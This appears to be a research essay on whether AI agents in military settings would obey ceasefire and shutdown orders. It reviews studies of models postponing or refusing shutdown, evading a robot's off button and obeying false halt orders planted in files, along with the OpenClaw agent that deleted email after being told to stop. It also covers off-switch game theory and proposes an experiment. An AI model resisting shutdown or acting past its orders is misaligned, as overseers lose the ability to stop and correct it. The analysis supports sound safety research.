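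Advance warning of a ceasefire could even make an agent speed up. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions. One was a notice that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must cease all activity. A response from the model Kimi K3 included the line "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Few responses treated the request as a deadline. But a ceasefire that begins at 06:00 does set a deadline, and an agent with a target list could reasonably conclude that it should finish the list by 05:59, which would not break the order.

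Finally, models that are trying to win tend to refuse truces. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) set 15 models against each other in a two-player war game in which a ceasefire stopped conventional attacks for three turns. Over 54 matches, models proposed 46 ceasefires and their opponents refused 43. Refusing often made sense, because the other side could use those three turns to finish a nuclear weapon. But an agent whose only stated goal is victory could also see a truce that its own government had signed as time for the enemy to rearm.

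### The case against it

Soldiers often receive orders to stop, and armies do not treat this as a conflict of purpose. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an essay published by the US National Defense University, argues that human command must keep the capacity to "redirect or terminate action" at every level, and lists mission cutoffs among the ordinary means of correction. On this view, an objective to destroy the launchers always meant "destroy them for as long as the command wants them destroyed", so the order to stop doesn't contradict it.

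This is a good argument about what the objective means, but it does not establish how an agent will interpret that objective. The company agents also got their goals from the organisation that later changed direction, and many of them acted against it anyway. The argument works only if the agent treats the command's continuing consent as part of its goal, which may depend on whether anyone wrote that condition down or trained the model to assume it. Annett and Giordano themselves say that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent.

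A truce may also achieve the purpose behind the agent's objective. Suppose the launchers are targets because their crews are shelling a town, and the shelling stops at 06:00. An agent that knows the reason for its mission has lost nothing. An agent told to promote American interests had no similar reason to welcome a company's turn to a global perspective. This argument is strongest when the mission order states the purpose and the truce is likely to hold. An agent given only a list of coordinates can't tell that the truce achieves the mission's purpose.

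An agent under a halt order would also usually have harmless options that the company agents lacked. A planning agent in a working headquarters could ask whether the order covers reconnaissance, record an objection, or keep its target list current in case fighting resumes. All of these would let it keep working toward the suspended goal without breaking the truce. An agent on a drone with a jammed link and ten minutes of fuel would have fewer such options.

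A test of disloyalty may also miss a more ordinary danger, which is an agent that loyally helps its superior do something forbidden. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instead covers cases in which the company's own interest conflicts with the law. Under a ceasefire, a local commander may want one more strike and have an agent that is entirely loyal to him. Training the agent not to blackmail its superiors would not help in that case.

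### Which halt orders come closest?

A withdrawal probably comes closest to the laboratory case. An agent ordered to hold a bridge fails if it gives the bridge up, and resuming the task later will not make up for the loss. Termination with no further mission is also close if it comes before the agent has met its objective. It closes the goal for good and removes the reason for running the agent, so it can also add something like a replacement threat. Termination involves no such loss when command declares the mission accomplished. Ceasefires and stand-downs usually leave the goal open, so the agent has less to defend. A recall could belong in either group, depending on whether command intends to send the unit out again.

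This ranking is an inference from the features, and the closest measurement partly contradicts it. Biyani and colleagues tested six stop messages on seven models, across three sets of coding work. In all three sets, the models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. On recorded sessions with real developers, they failed to comply with that message in 0.3 per cent of cases, compared with 2.7 per cent for a bare instruction to stop now.

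A cancelled coding task closely resembles a terminated mission, but the cancellation message also told the agent that nobody had any further use for its work, and a coding agent has no wider goal for which the work might still matter. When an army is ordered to withdraw from a bridge, the bridge is still as useful as it was the day before. The result is therefore better evidence about missions that a commander declares void than about retreats. It also suggests that an easy precaution is to tell the agent that the objective no longer counts, as well as telling it to stop.

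### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical answer to why a well-designed agent would accept an order to stop. It models a robot whose payoff is whatever the human gains, but which is unsure what the human would gain from a particular action. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

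Suppose the action is a strike. It is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because it destroys a launcher, and −20 with probability 0.4, because something makes it a terrible mistake. The agent does not know which case it is in, but the human does. The three options then have these average values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

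Deferring does better because the human allows the good strike and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is then strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure that its strike is good gets 9.9 from deferring and 9.7 from acting.

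The whole advantage of deferring comes from what the agent can learn from the human's choice. If the agent is certain that the strike is worth +10, it expects to learn nothing, and acting and deferring are both worth 10 as long as the human makes no mistakes. If there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop the strike, acting is worth more. With a 5 per cent chance of that error, deferring is worth only 9.5.

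Human error erodes the advantage for a less certain agent too. Say the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever case they are in. In the original example, deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. It falls to zero when the human is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. The more confident the agent is, the less error it takes:

| Agent's confidence in the strike | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being best | Best option beyond that |
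|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switch off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Strike |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | About 10% | Strike |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all | Strike |

The last column matters most for halt orders. An agent that doubts its commander stops if it also doubts the strike, but otherwise it carries out the strike.

The trade-off is the same in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more realistic model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not defer to its passenger because it knows where to go and a toddler should not have control of an off switch. Later work keeps the basic result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem of the overconfident agent and adds that a very uncertain one would wait for approval so often that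 it would be useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's judgement is imperfect, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

### A truce the agent has not heard of

Now suppose that two governments signed a truce at midnight, and the commander knows about it but the agent does not. The agent has identified a launcher correctly, checked for civilians and concluded that the strike is certain to be worth +10. It is right about everything it can see, but the strike would break the truce, so its real value is −20 or far worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent that knows exactly what a person wants can still cause a disaster if it lacks a fact that the person has.

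The remedy is for the agent to allow for facts it cannot see. If it assumes a 10 per cent chance that something like a truce has turned its good strike into a bad one, striking is worth 7 on average and deferring is worth 9. It should defer as long as it thinks the commander is wrong less than about 18 per cent of the time. An order to stop is evidence that such a fact exists.

An order can be "wrong" here because it is stale, garbled or forged, as well as because the commander judged badly. Each of these makes the order a less reliable guide to the facts, so each gives the agent the same kind of reason to doubt it. A force that trains its agents to expect fake messages from the enemy therefore also gives them a reason to discount a real ceasefire, unless they can check who sent it.

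The commander's knowledge also has gaps. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where neither side sees everything. If the human knows all that the agent knows, the agent can always defer. If each knows something the other doesn't, the agent's best choice can be to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In one example, only the user knows whether a computer runs the older or newer of two operating systems, and only the agent knows which of them a piece of code was written for. If the agent always waits for approval, the pair gains 1 on average. If it runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code, which could crash the machine, the pair gains 1.75.

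This implies that in a ceasefire, an agent could skip the commander's approval and still be serving the commander's interests as well as it can, given what each of them knows. Garber and colleagues show that trying to fix this by giving the human more information, or by letting the human and the agent exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes the best agent defer less. If the agent can pass on everything it observes, the commander can safely make every decision, but a wartime radio link is unlikely to carry that much. Both versions of the game also assume that waiting for the human has no downside.

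The off-switch game describes an ideal helper, and nobody has shown that language models weigh orders as it does. The game also relies on the agent to ask a human. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents built on language models take over the decision of when to ask. Even if programmers write an explicit rule for this, the model has to interpret it. An agent that has not been told about the truce may have no reason to ask, so commanders cannot rely on it to do so and have to make sure the order reaches it.

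### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story about a military AI defying an order not to attack involves an agent that is certain of its objective. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the Society's summary, quoted by Willison (2023), a simulated drone had the task of destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Training had taught the drone that destroying the missiles was the preferred outcome, so it treated each no-go as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the rest of the story, in which the trainers penalised the drone for killing the operator and it then destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's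 orders.

No such test took place. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* reports that Hamilton contacted the Society's magazine to say he had misspoken. Gizmodo Australia carries the Society's clarification that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, based on plausible scenarios, not a real Air Force simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, though people still repeat it as if it were.

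As a thought experiment, the drone story fairly illustrates the last row of the table above. The drone is rewarded for destroying missile sites, not for achieving whatever its operator values, so a no-go gives it no information about whether a strike is worth making and only lowers its score. The tower example shows why penalizing particular harms is a poor fix, since the drone still has the same reason to look for another way around the operator.

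The story also assumes that the drone may fire whenever it receives no instruction, since destroying the tower would not help it otherwise. If it needed an explicit "go" for each strike, cutting the link would leave it unable to attack. A no-go withholds permission for only one strike while the mission continues, so even if the story were true, it would be little evidence of how an agent responds when the whole mission stops.

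### The experiment that would test it

Researchers could test the question with a simulated headquarters, one agent that has tools for tasking simulated drones, and one objective, such as destroying the launchers in a valley. They would then vary three things.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| The order | None; a switch to a different target; a 72-hour ceasefire; a stand-down; a withdrawal; termination with no further task |
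| Replacement | No mention; notice that another system will take over the agent's role that evening |
| Wording of the objective | Plain; absolute ("at all costs"); plain, with the purpose of the mission and the commander's right to end it |

That makes 36 combinations, or 3,600 runs per model at 100 runs each. Even if a model never struck after the order in any of the 100 runs of a given combination, its true strike rate there could still be 3 or 4 per cent. This much repetition is necessary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put eight leading models through expert-written nuclear scenarios and found that answers often changed from run to run and that the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. The choices also depended more on which country the model was acting for than on sentences urging a nuclear strike, so the experimenters should keep the country fixed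 or rotate it evenly.

Much of what a ceasefire test would need already exists. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts an earlier simulation in which language models act for nations in a crisis, and gives them a set of actions suited to modern warfare. Ricci's war game already includes ceasefires, but the game engine enforces them, so no model can break one, and the offer comes from the enemy instead of the agent's own commander. The method of Biyani and colleagues would supply the missing order from the commander. They insert a stop request at different points in a recorded task and give the agent a tool for checking the sender's signature, which helps separate doubt about the sender from unwillingness to stop. Military exercise logs would be good raw material, because when Biyani and colleagues built their tests from real developers' sessions, outside judges found them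 harder to recognise as tests.

Every version should leave the agent some harmless options, such as querying the order or recording an objection, and shouldn't count these as failures. Experimenters should score the simulation's log of strikes, not the agent's own report. In half the runs, they could also ask the agent to restate the order before it continues, which would show whether an agent that keeps striking has misread the order or refused it. They shouldn't ask in every run, because the question may itself remind the agent to obey.

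If agents defend their goals, strikes after the order should be most common under withdrawal and unfinished termination, and the absolute wording should make them more common still. If replacement is the trigger, the evening takeover notice should raise the rate of strikes whatever the order is. Agents that carry on just as often after a simple change of target are probably showing the same inertia as the share-trading models. Attacks on forbidden targets when no order has arrived would suggest a general disregard for rules. If the problem appeared only under "at all costs" and disappeared when the order included its purpose, the armed forces could remove much of the risk by changing how they write mission orders, without waiting for a better model.

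## Do AI agents stop in the middle of a task when told to?

AI agents usually stop when told to. In October 2026 Biyani and colleagues published the largest test so far, in which seven AI models received authorised requests to stop while working on software. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of work. Some models did much worse, and one failed to stop almost half the time when it had no way to check who had sent the request.

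Each agent received an order to drop an unfinished task, which is the position a ceasefire would put an agent in. However, none of the agents had weapons, and nobody mentioned a war.

### How the researchers interrupted the agents

With their method, ShutdownMod, the researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway through, insert a stop request and give the result to a model as the history of its task. The model then writes the next reply. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs for an agent to do by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent. Using six versions of the request and ten interruption points per recording, they ran 3,000 trials per model on each source, or 63,000 in all.

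The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to an emergency halt from a human overseer. In one, a production system had failed and needed the agent's resources. The other three cited a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted token budget.

The agent could stop, postpone stopping, refuse to stop, or ask for a check of the sender's signature. Its instructions already contained a code identifying the trusted operator's cryptographic key, and a separate program checked the signature. The check showed only who had sent the request, so the agent still had to decide how to respond. It could also stop without asking for a check.

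### How often they carried on

Non-compliance here means that the agent postponed the stop, refused it or went on issuing commands for its task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
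| GPT-5.6-Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Qwen and DeepSeek account for about four-fifths of the failures on each source. The 3,000 trials behind each figure reuse the same 50 recordings, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that a model would always stop.

These figures leave out replies that contained neither a decision nor any work, such as blank or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek gave no decision in 20 per cent of trials and Qwen in 14 per cent. If only a clear decision to stop counts as success, DeepSeek stopped in 71.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench trials and Qwen in 73.9 per cent. The reply format may have caused some of the failures, because the agent had to fill in several fields correctly. But an officer who needs to know at 06:00 which agents have stopped would have to treat a garbled reply as a "no".

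Even a low failure rate also matters when a force runs many agents. If it runs 500 and each has a 1 per cent chance of carrying on after a ceasefire, five will do so on average. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all 500 stop is below 1 per cent. In practice, copies of the same model that receive the same message would probably tend to fail together. This makes it more likely that all of them stop, but it also means that many more may carry on when a failure does occur.

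### How the wording of the order affected compliance

The table gives the rate of non-compliance for each message, across all seven models.

| Message | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Plain stop | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Emergency halt from an overseer | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production outage | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
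| Token budget nearly used up | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Agents complied most often with the cancellation message, the closest of the six to mission termination. Its lead over the next-best message was always within the margin of error, and only its lead over the worst was clear each time. No message was worst everywhere, and the same model's compliance with the same message could vary widely between types of work. Qwen failed to comply with 27.5 per cent of the outage messages on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 per cent on SWE-bench. The messages also differ in several ways, including sender, urgency and the reason given, so it is unclear from the results which of these made the difference.

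The plain stop order had the worst results on SWE-chat, but many of those failures look more like choosing the wrong command than resisting the order. In 46 per cent of the failures that the researchers could classify, the agent said it accepted the order but then chose the command for postponing it, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. A military system with separate commands for hold, delay and abort could produce the same error, and a simpler menu might fix it.

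### The reasons agents gave

Another model sorted the failures by the reason the agent wrote down. In 52 per cent of the failures on SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason and continued its technical work. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39 per cent, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these cases came from Qwen, and few of the agents that voiced suspicion used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common reason, at 26 per cent, was that the task took priority. On each source, the agent described its work as nearly finished in 5 to 14 per cent of failures. A few agents read the request as a deadline.

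Agents gave different reasons for ignoring different messages. When they ignored the production outage on Terminal-Bench, they called it suspicious 71 per cent of the time. When they ignored a scheduled shutdown, they most often put the task first, in 48 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench and 70 per cent on SWE-chat. This complicates drafting a halt order, because an order with a dramatic explanation can look like a trick, while a routine one can look less important than the mission. These reasons come only from the agents' written explanations, so they are weak evidence of motive.

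### Does an agent resist more when it has nearly finished?

On SWE-bench, agents failed to stop more often when the order came late, as expected if they protect work they have almost completed. Non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent for orders in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent for orders in the last, and from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for DeepSeek. More of the late failures involved an agent that said it was nearly done.

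The other two sources don't fit this pattern. On Terminal-Bench the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent just after the midpoint and fell to 1.9 per cent by the end. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it stopped treating the request as suspicious once it had a longer history. On SWE-chat the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. The researchers measured position by counting messages, so an interruption halfway through a recording might have come when the agent had done most of its work or hardly any. These results are not a good basis for predicting that an order to abort in the last minute of a mission would fail more often than an early one.

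### Agents that verified the order and still carried on

The most worrying failures are those in which the agent knew the order was genuine. They made up 11 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 61 per cent on SWE-chat. They were rare, occurring in about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 per cent of all trials respectively. In one case, Kimi K3 checked a scheduled shutdown, found it was authentic and postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

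On SWE-chat, 81 per cent of these verified failures were postponements. In an office, a short delay to save finished work can be harmless, and some managers would want it. But a ceasefire forbids delaying in order to finish a strike, even when only the release of the weapon remains.

Agents that verified the request complied more often than those that didn't. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 per cent of the trials in which it verified the request and in 28.7 per cent of the rest. This doesn't show that verifying makes an agent comply, because the agents chose whether to verify, and one that had already dismissed the message as fake may not have checked it. Agents can also stop without verifying. GPT-5.6-Sol verified the request in only 7 to 23 per cent of its trials, depending on the source, but almost always stopped.

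Many of the agents that kept working after being told to stop did so without announcing it. On SWE-chat, 70 per cent of the non-compliant agents openly postponed or refused the stop, compared with 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 17 per cent on SWE-bench. Most of the others kept issuing commands. A headquarters that checked only for refusals would have missed most of the failures on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, so it would need to monitor what its agents do.

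### When agents had no way to check

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six messages as plain text, with no trusted operator. They ran 300 trials per model on each of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate was 47.5 per cent for Qwen (11.7 per cent in the main runs), 29.1 per cent for Kimi (3.9 per cent) and 23.0 per cent for Fable 5 (0 per cent).

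That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the check. In the runs without it, the researchers counted a reply with no decision as non-compliance, which they didn't do in the main runs. Counting every failure to stop in both sets of runs gives a fairer picture:

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to stop, with the check available | Failed to stop, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
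| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Six of the seven models still did better with the check, most of them by a wide margin. DeepSeek did far worse with it, mainly because many of its replies contained no decision. The extra commands may have confused it. Military engineers who add authentication to a halt order should therefore test whether their agent can handle the procedure, since a safeguard the agent mishandles can do more harm than good.

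Fable 5's result also depends heavily on the token-budget warning, which accounted for about half of its failures. The model failed to stop after 70 per cent of these warnings and after 4 to 28 per cent of the other messages.

In a smaller side test, 19 models received only the plain stop instruction, once on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen failed to comply in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 44 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in none, so a buyer can't assume that two models from the same developer will stop equally readily.

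### Ignoring real orders and obeying false ones

An enemy can easily switch off an agent that stops whenever a message tells it to. Biyani and colleagues tested this too, again without the signature check, by hiding the overseer's emergency halt in data the agent had to read for its task, such as a spreadsheet or code. Nobody in authority had sent the order, so in this test the agent failed if it stopped. Each model received 32 of these false orders.

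| Model | Failed to stop, all six genuine messages | Failed to stop, genuine overseer's halt | Obeyed a false overseer's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

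The first and last columns suggest a trade-off between obeying genuine orders and rejecting false ones. Gemini obeyed almost every genuine order and most of the false ones, while Qwen obeyed none of the false ones but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. Only DeepSeek did fairly well on both. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check where a request came from reduce one kind of failure by increasing the other.

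This looks less like a general rule in the middle column, which covers only the message that the researchers also used as the false order. Several models usually obeyed that message when it was genuine and ignored it when it was false. Kimi and DeepSeek never missed the genuine version and obeyed 5 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 missed 2 of 50 and obeyed 1 of 32. The wording was the same, so these models must have used some other clue, probably where the text appeared. False orders were inside a file, and genuine ones came at the end of the terminal's output. That clue is useful as long as the enemy can't put text there. The samples are also small, so one failure in 32 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent.

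Where a stop order should appear is a matter of convention. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents halt partway through a routine server check, and one of its two methods for sending a genuine halt adds it to the output of a command the agent ran. A model trained to ignore instructions in such output might ignore that halt, but training it to obey them would make it easier to fool.

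The trade-off is much older than AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates it with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, people at a station in Massachusetts walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed the button. The man later died. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and a sudden halt can injure riders.

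How suspicious should a military agent be? Suppose it thinks a halt order is genuine with probability *p*. Ignoring a genuine order does harm *M*, and obeying a false one does harm *F*. Stopping is then the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or in other words *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If breaking a truce is nine times as bad as halting needlessly, the agent should stop whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the order is real. That threshold would suit an agent that plans strikes. An agent that defends a town against incoming missiles needs a higher threshold, because obeying a false order to stand down could be catastrophic. If obeying a false order is nine times as bad as ignoring a real one, the agent should be at least 90 per cent sure that the order is real before it stops.

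An agent that stops when there is a 10 per cent chance that the order is real is easy to disable, so an enemy will send it more false orders, which makes each order it receives less likely to be real. Raising the threshold makes the agent obey fewer false orders but ignore more real ones. A signature that the enemy can't forge reduces both errors, provided that the agent checks for it and obeys the orders that carry it.

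### Unfinished tasks and a shutdown within reach

The agents in these trials could only answer a request. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, reports an earlier experiment in which the shutdown mechanism was part of the agent's environment, and the results were much worse. As Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

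When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, which earlier runs had lacked, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

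Schlatter and colleagues also found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, according to a small replication that BlueDot published by a participant in its AI safety courses. This is surprising, because in the share-trading tests GPT-5.1 kept to the system prompt when a later message contradicted it. Nobody has shown why the pattern reversed. The system prompt may therefore not be the strongest place for a force to put a standing instruction such as "obey any ceasefire".

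The replication used one model, o4-mini, with the instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of runs in the original. It complied every time when given clearer wording that researchers at Google DeepMind had devised. Thorstad reports that the DeepMind team got the same result with three models by explaining exactly what the agent had to do to allow the shutdown. Those models complied even when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This suggests that the resistance came from conflicting instructions rather than a general aversion to being shut down.

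Thorstad gives several reasons not to read too much into the original experiment. It used a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction came from one model, Grok 4. These are strong objections to the claim he is disputing, that future AI systems will resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. They are less reassuring about ceasefires, because wartime orders are often hurried. If agents carry on because nobody made clear which instruction comes first, a hurried order that leaves this unclear could cause the same problem.

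Newer models may also behave better. Grok 4.6 failed to comply in at most 0.4 per cent of Biyani and colleagues' main trials for any source. But the two tests differ too much to measure any improvement, because Grok 4.6 had no access to a shutdown mechanism.

### A robot dog and a red button

Palisade Research, the group behind the maths experiment, then ran a similar test with a robot dog. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled the dog, saw through its camera and had the task of patrolling a room. The room contained a large red button that would shut the robot down on its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it in the simulated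 trials.

This test is the closest in this area to a military job, because armies patrol and the agent was moving a physical machine. Its result is evidence against the low rates in the software trials. But ten trials are too few to estimate the frequency precisely, since a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could easily produce 3 failures. The demonstration also tests the robot's design as much as the model, because the model could not have prevented the shutdown if the button had cut the power directly.

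### An inbox in February 2026

At least one well-documented failure to stop happened outside a laboratory. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). On 23 February she reported that it had gone ahead without her approval. She sent it messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., the last in capitals, but it kept working through the inbox. She finally ended it from the Mac mini in her home where it was running, and said she had to run to the machine "like I was defusing a bomb" (Goldman, 2026).

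Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's explanation is that the inbox was too big. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when it runs out of room, the software replaces the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait for approval. The same setup had worked well during weeks of testing on a small practice inbox.

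Compaction explains why the agent began to delete without permission, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages after the compaction. The agent may not have read them until it finished what it was doing, or it may have read them and continued anyway. The public accounts don't show which happened. The same uncertainty applies to the drone that hits a truck at twenty past six.

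On a long military mission, too, an instruction given at the start, such as "cease all strikes on order", may no longer be in the agent's context when the order arrives. A successful trial on a small task doesn't show that the agent will retain the instruction through a large one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found a related weakness in web agents. When users added to a request, revised it or withdrew part of it midway, even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

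The rest of Yue's email survived because there was a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Many systems seem to lack one. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent. When someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the technical means were usually missing, rather than the legal authority.

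### Good at stopping, bad at goal conflict

Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the models that stop most readily. It failed to comply in about 1 per cent of the main trials or fewer for every source. But it was one of the two worst of ten models in Zhang and colleagues' tests of goal conflict and other threats. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, it quietly sabotaged a decision that its project lead had called final.

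The results may differ because the two kinds of test require different things of the agent. A stop request names a specific act, and Gemini may tend to follow the latest message, which would also explain why it obeyed 26 of 32 false orders. In the goal-conflict scenarios, no message requests a particular act at the decisive moment, and the agent has to refrain from harm on its own. This is a guess, because nobody has run both tests on one model in a way that would isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, a military buyer can't infer from a good stopping score that an agent will accept a change of goal, or the reverse.

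### What the stopping tests leave out

All the tasks in ShutdownMod were software work, and the agents' goals came from ordinary instructions. An agent might behave differently if it had developed its own goal during training. The researchers also blocked any commands the agents issued, so they measured only the agents' decisions. An agent passed if it answered "stop", although nothing showed that it would have stayed stopped.

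*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests automatically, counts a failure when an agent acknowledges an order to stop but keeps working, carries out actions already in its queue, or resumes without clearance. A military test should check for all three, because a truce can break days after it begins as easily as at the start.

The trials are probably not much distorted by agents recognising them as tests, at least on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Adding the stop request raised the average score for SWE-chat from 0.43 to 0.79, but transcripts of real use scored 0.81. The two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and above. However, the agents under test may have noticed things that these judges missed.

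The largest gap is that every trial began after the order to stop had been sent. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have passed them all. A planning agent that briefs a commander on whether the enemy is keeping to a truce has many chances to do this without disobeying anyone.

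## What happens while the order is still on its way?

In all of those trials, the agent already had the order. In a war, even a perfectly obedient agent will keep attacking until the order reaches it.

A halt order passes through six stages. Someone issues it and others relay it. Then the unit or agent has to receive it, believe it, understand it and act on it.

| Stage | How it can fail | Example |
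|---|---|---|
| Issued | Nobody has sent an order, or nobody knows whom to send it to | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
| Relayed | A headquarters or a link along the way is slow or destroyed | Iranian field units, April 2026 (disputed) |
| Received | The recipient has no means of hearing it | The Zaporizhzhia drones, July 2026 |
| Believed | The recipient takes it for a trick | Hiroo Onoda, 1945 to 1974 |
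| Understood | The recipient reads it differently from the sender | The Light Brigade, 1854 |
| Acted on | The recipient accepts it but finishes the job first | Kimi K3, which verified a shutdown and postponed it |

### Peace at the speed of a ship

British and American delegates signed the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, on 24 December 1814. Two weeks later the British attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men. Under Article 2 of the treaty, the fighting would end only once both governments had ratified it, and they exchanged ratifications in Washington on 17 February 1815. There was therefore no order to stop in January that could have arrived late, although people often blame the battle on slow news of the peace.

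After ratification, both sides had to immediately send orders to cease hostilities. The drafters knew that some ships wouldn't receive them for months. Captains could normally keep the enemy vessels they captured, so Article 2 set a period for each sea and required both sides to return any ship taken after that period ended.

| Waters | Days after ratification | Date in 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Off the coast of North America | 12 | 1 March |
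| Rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish channels, the Gulf of Mexico, the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
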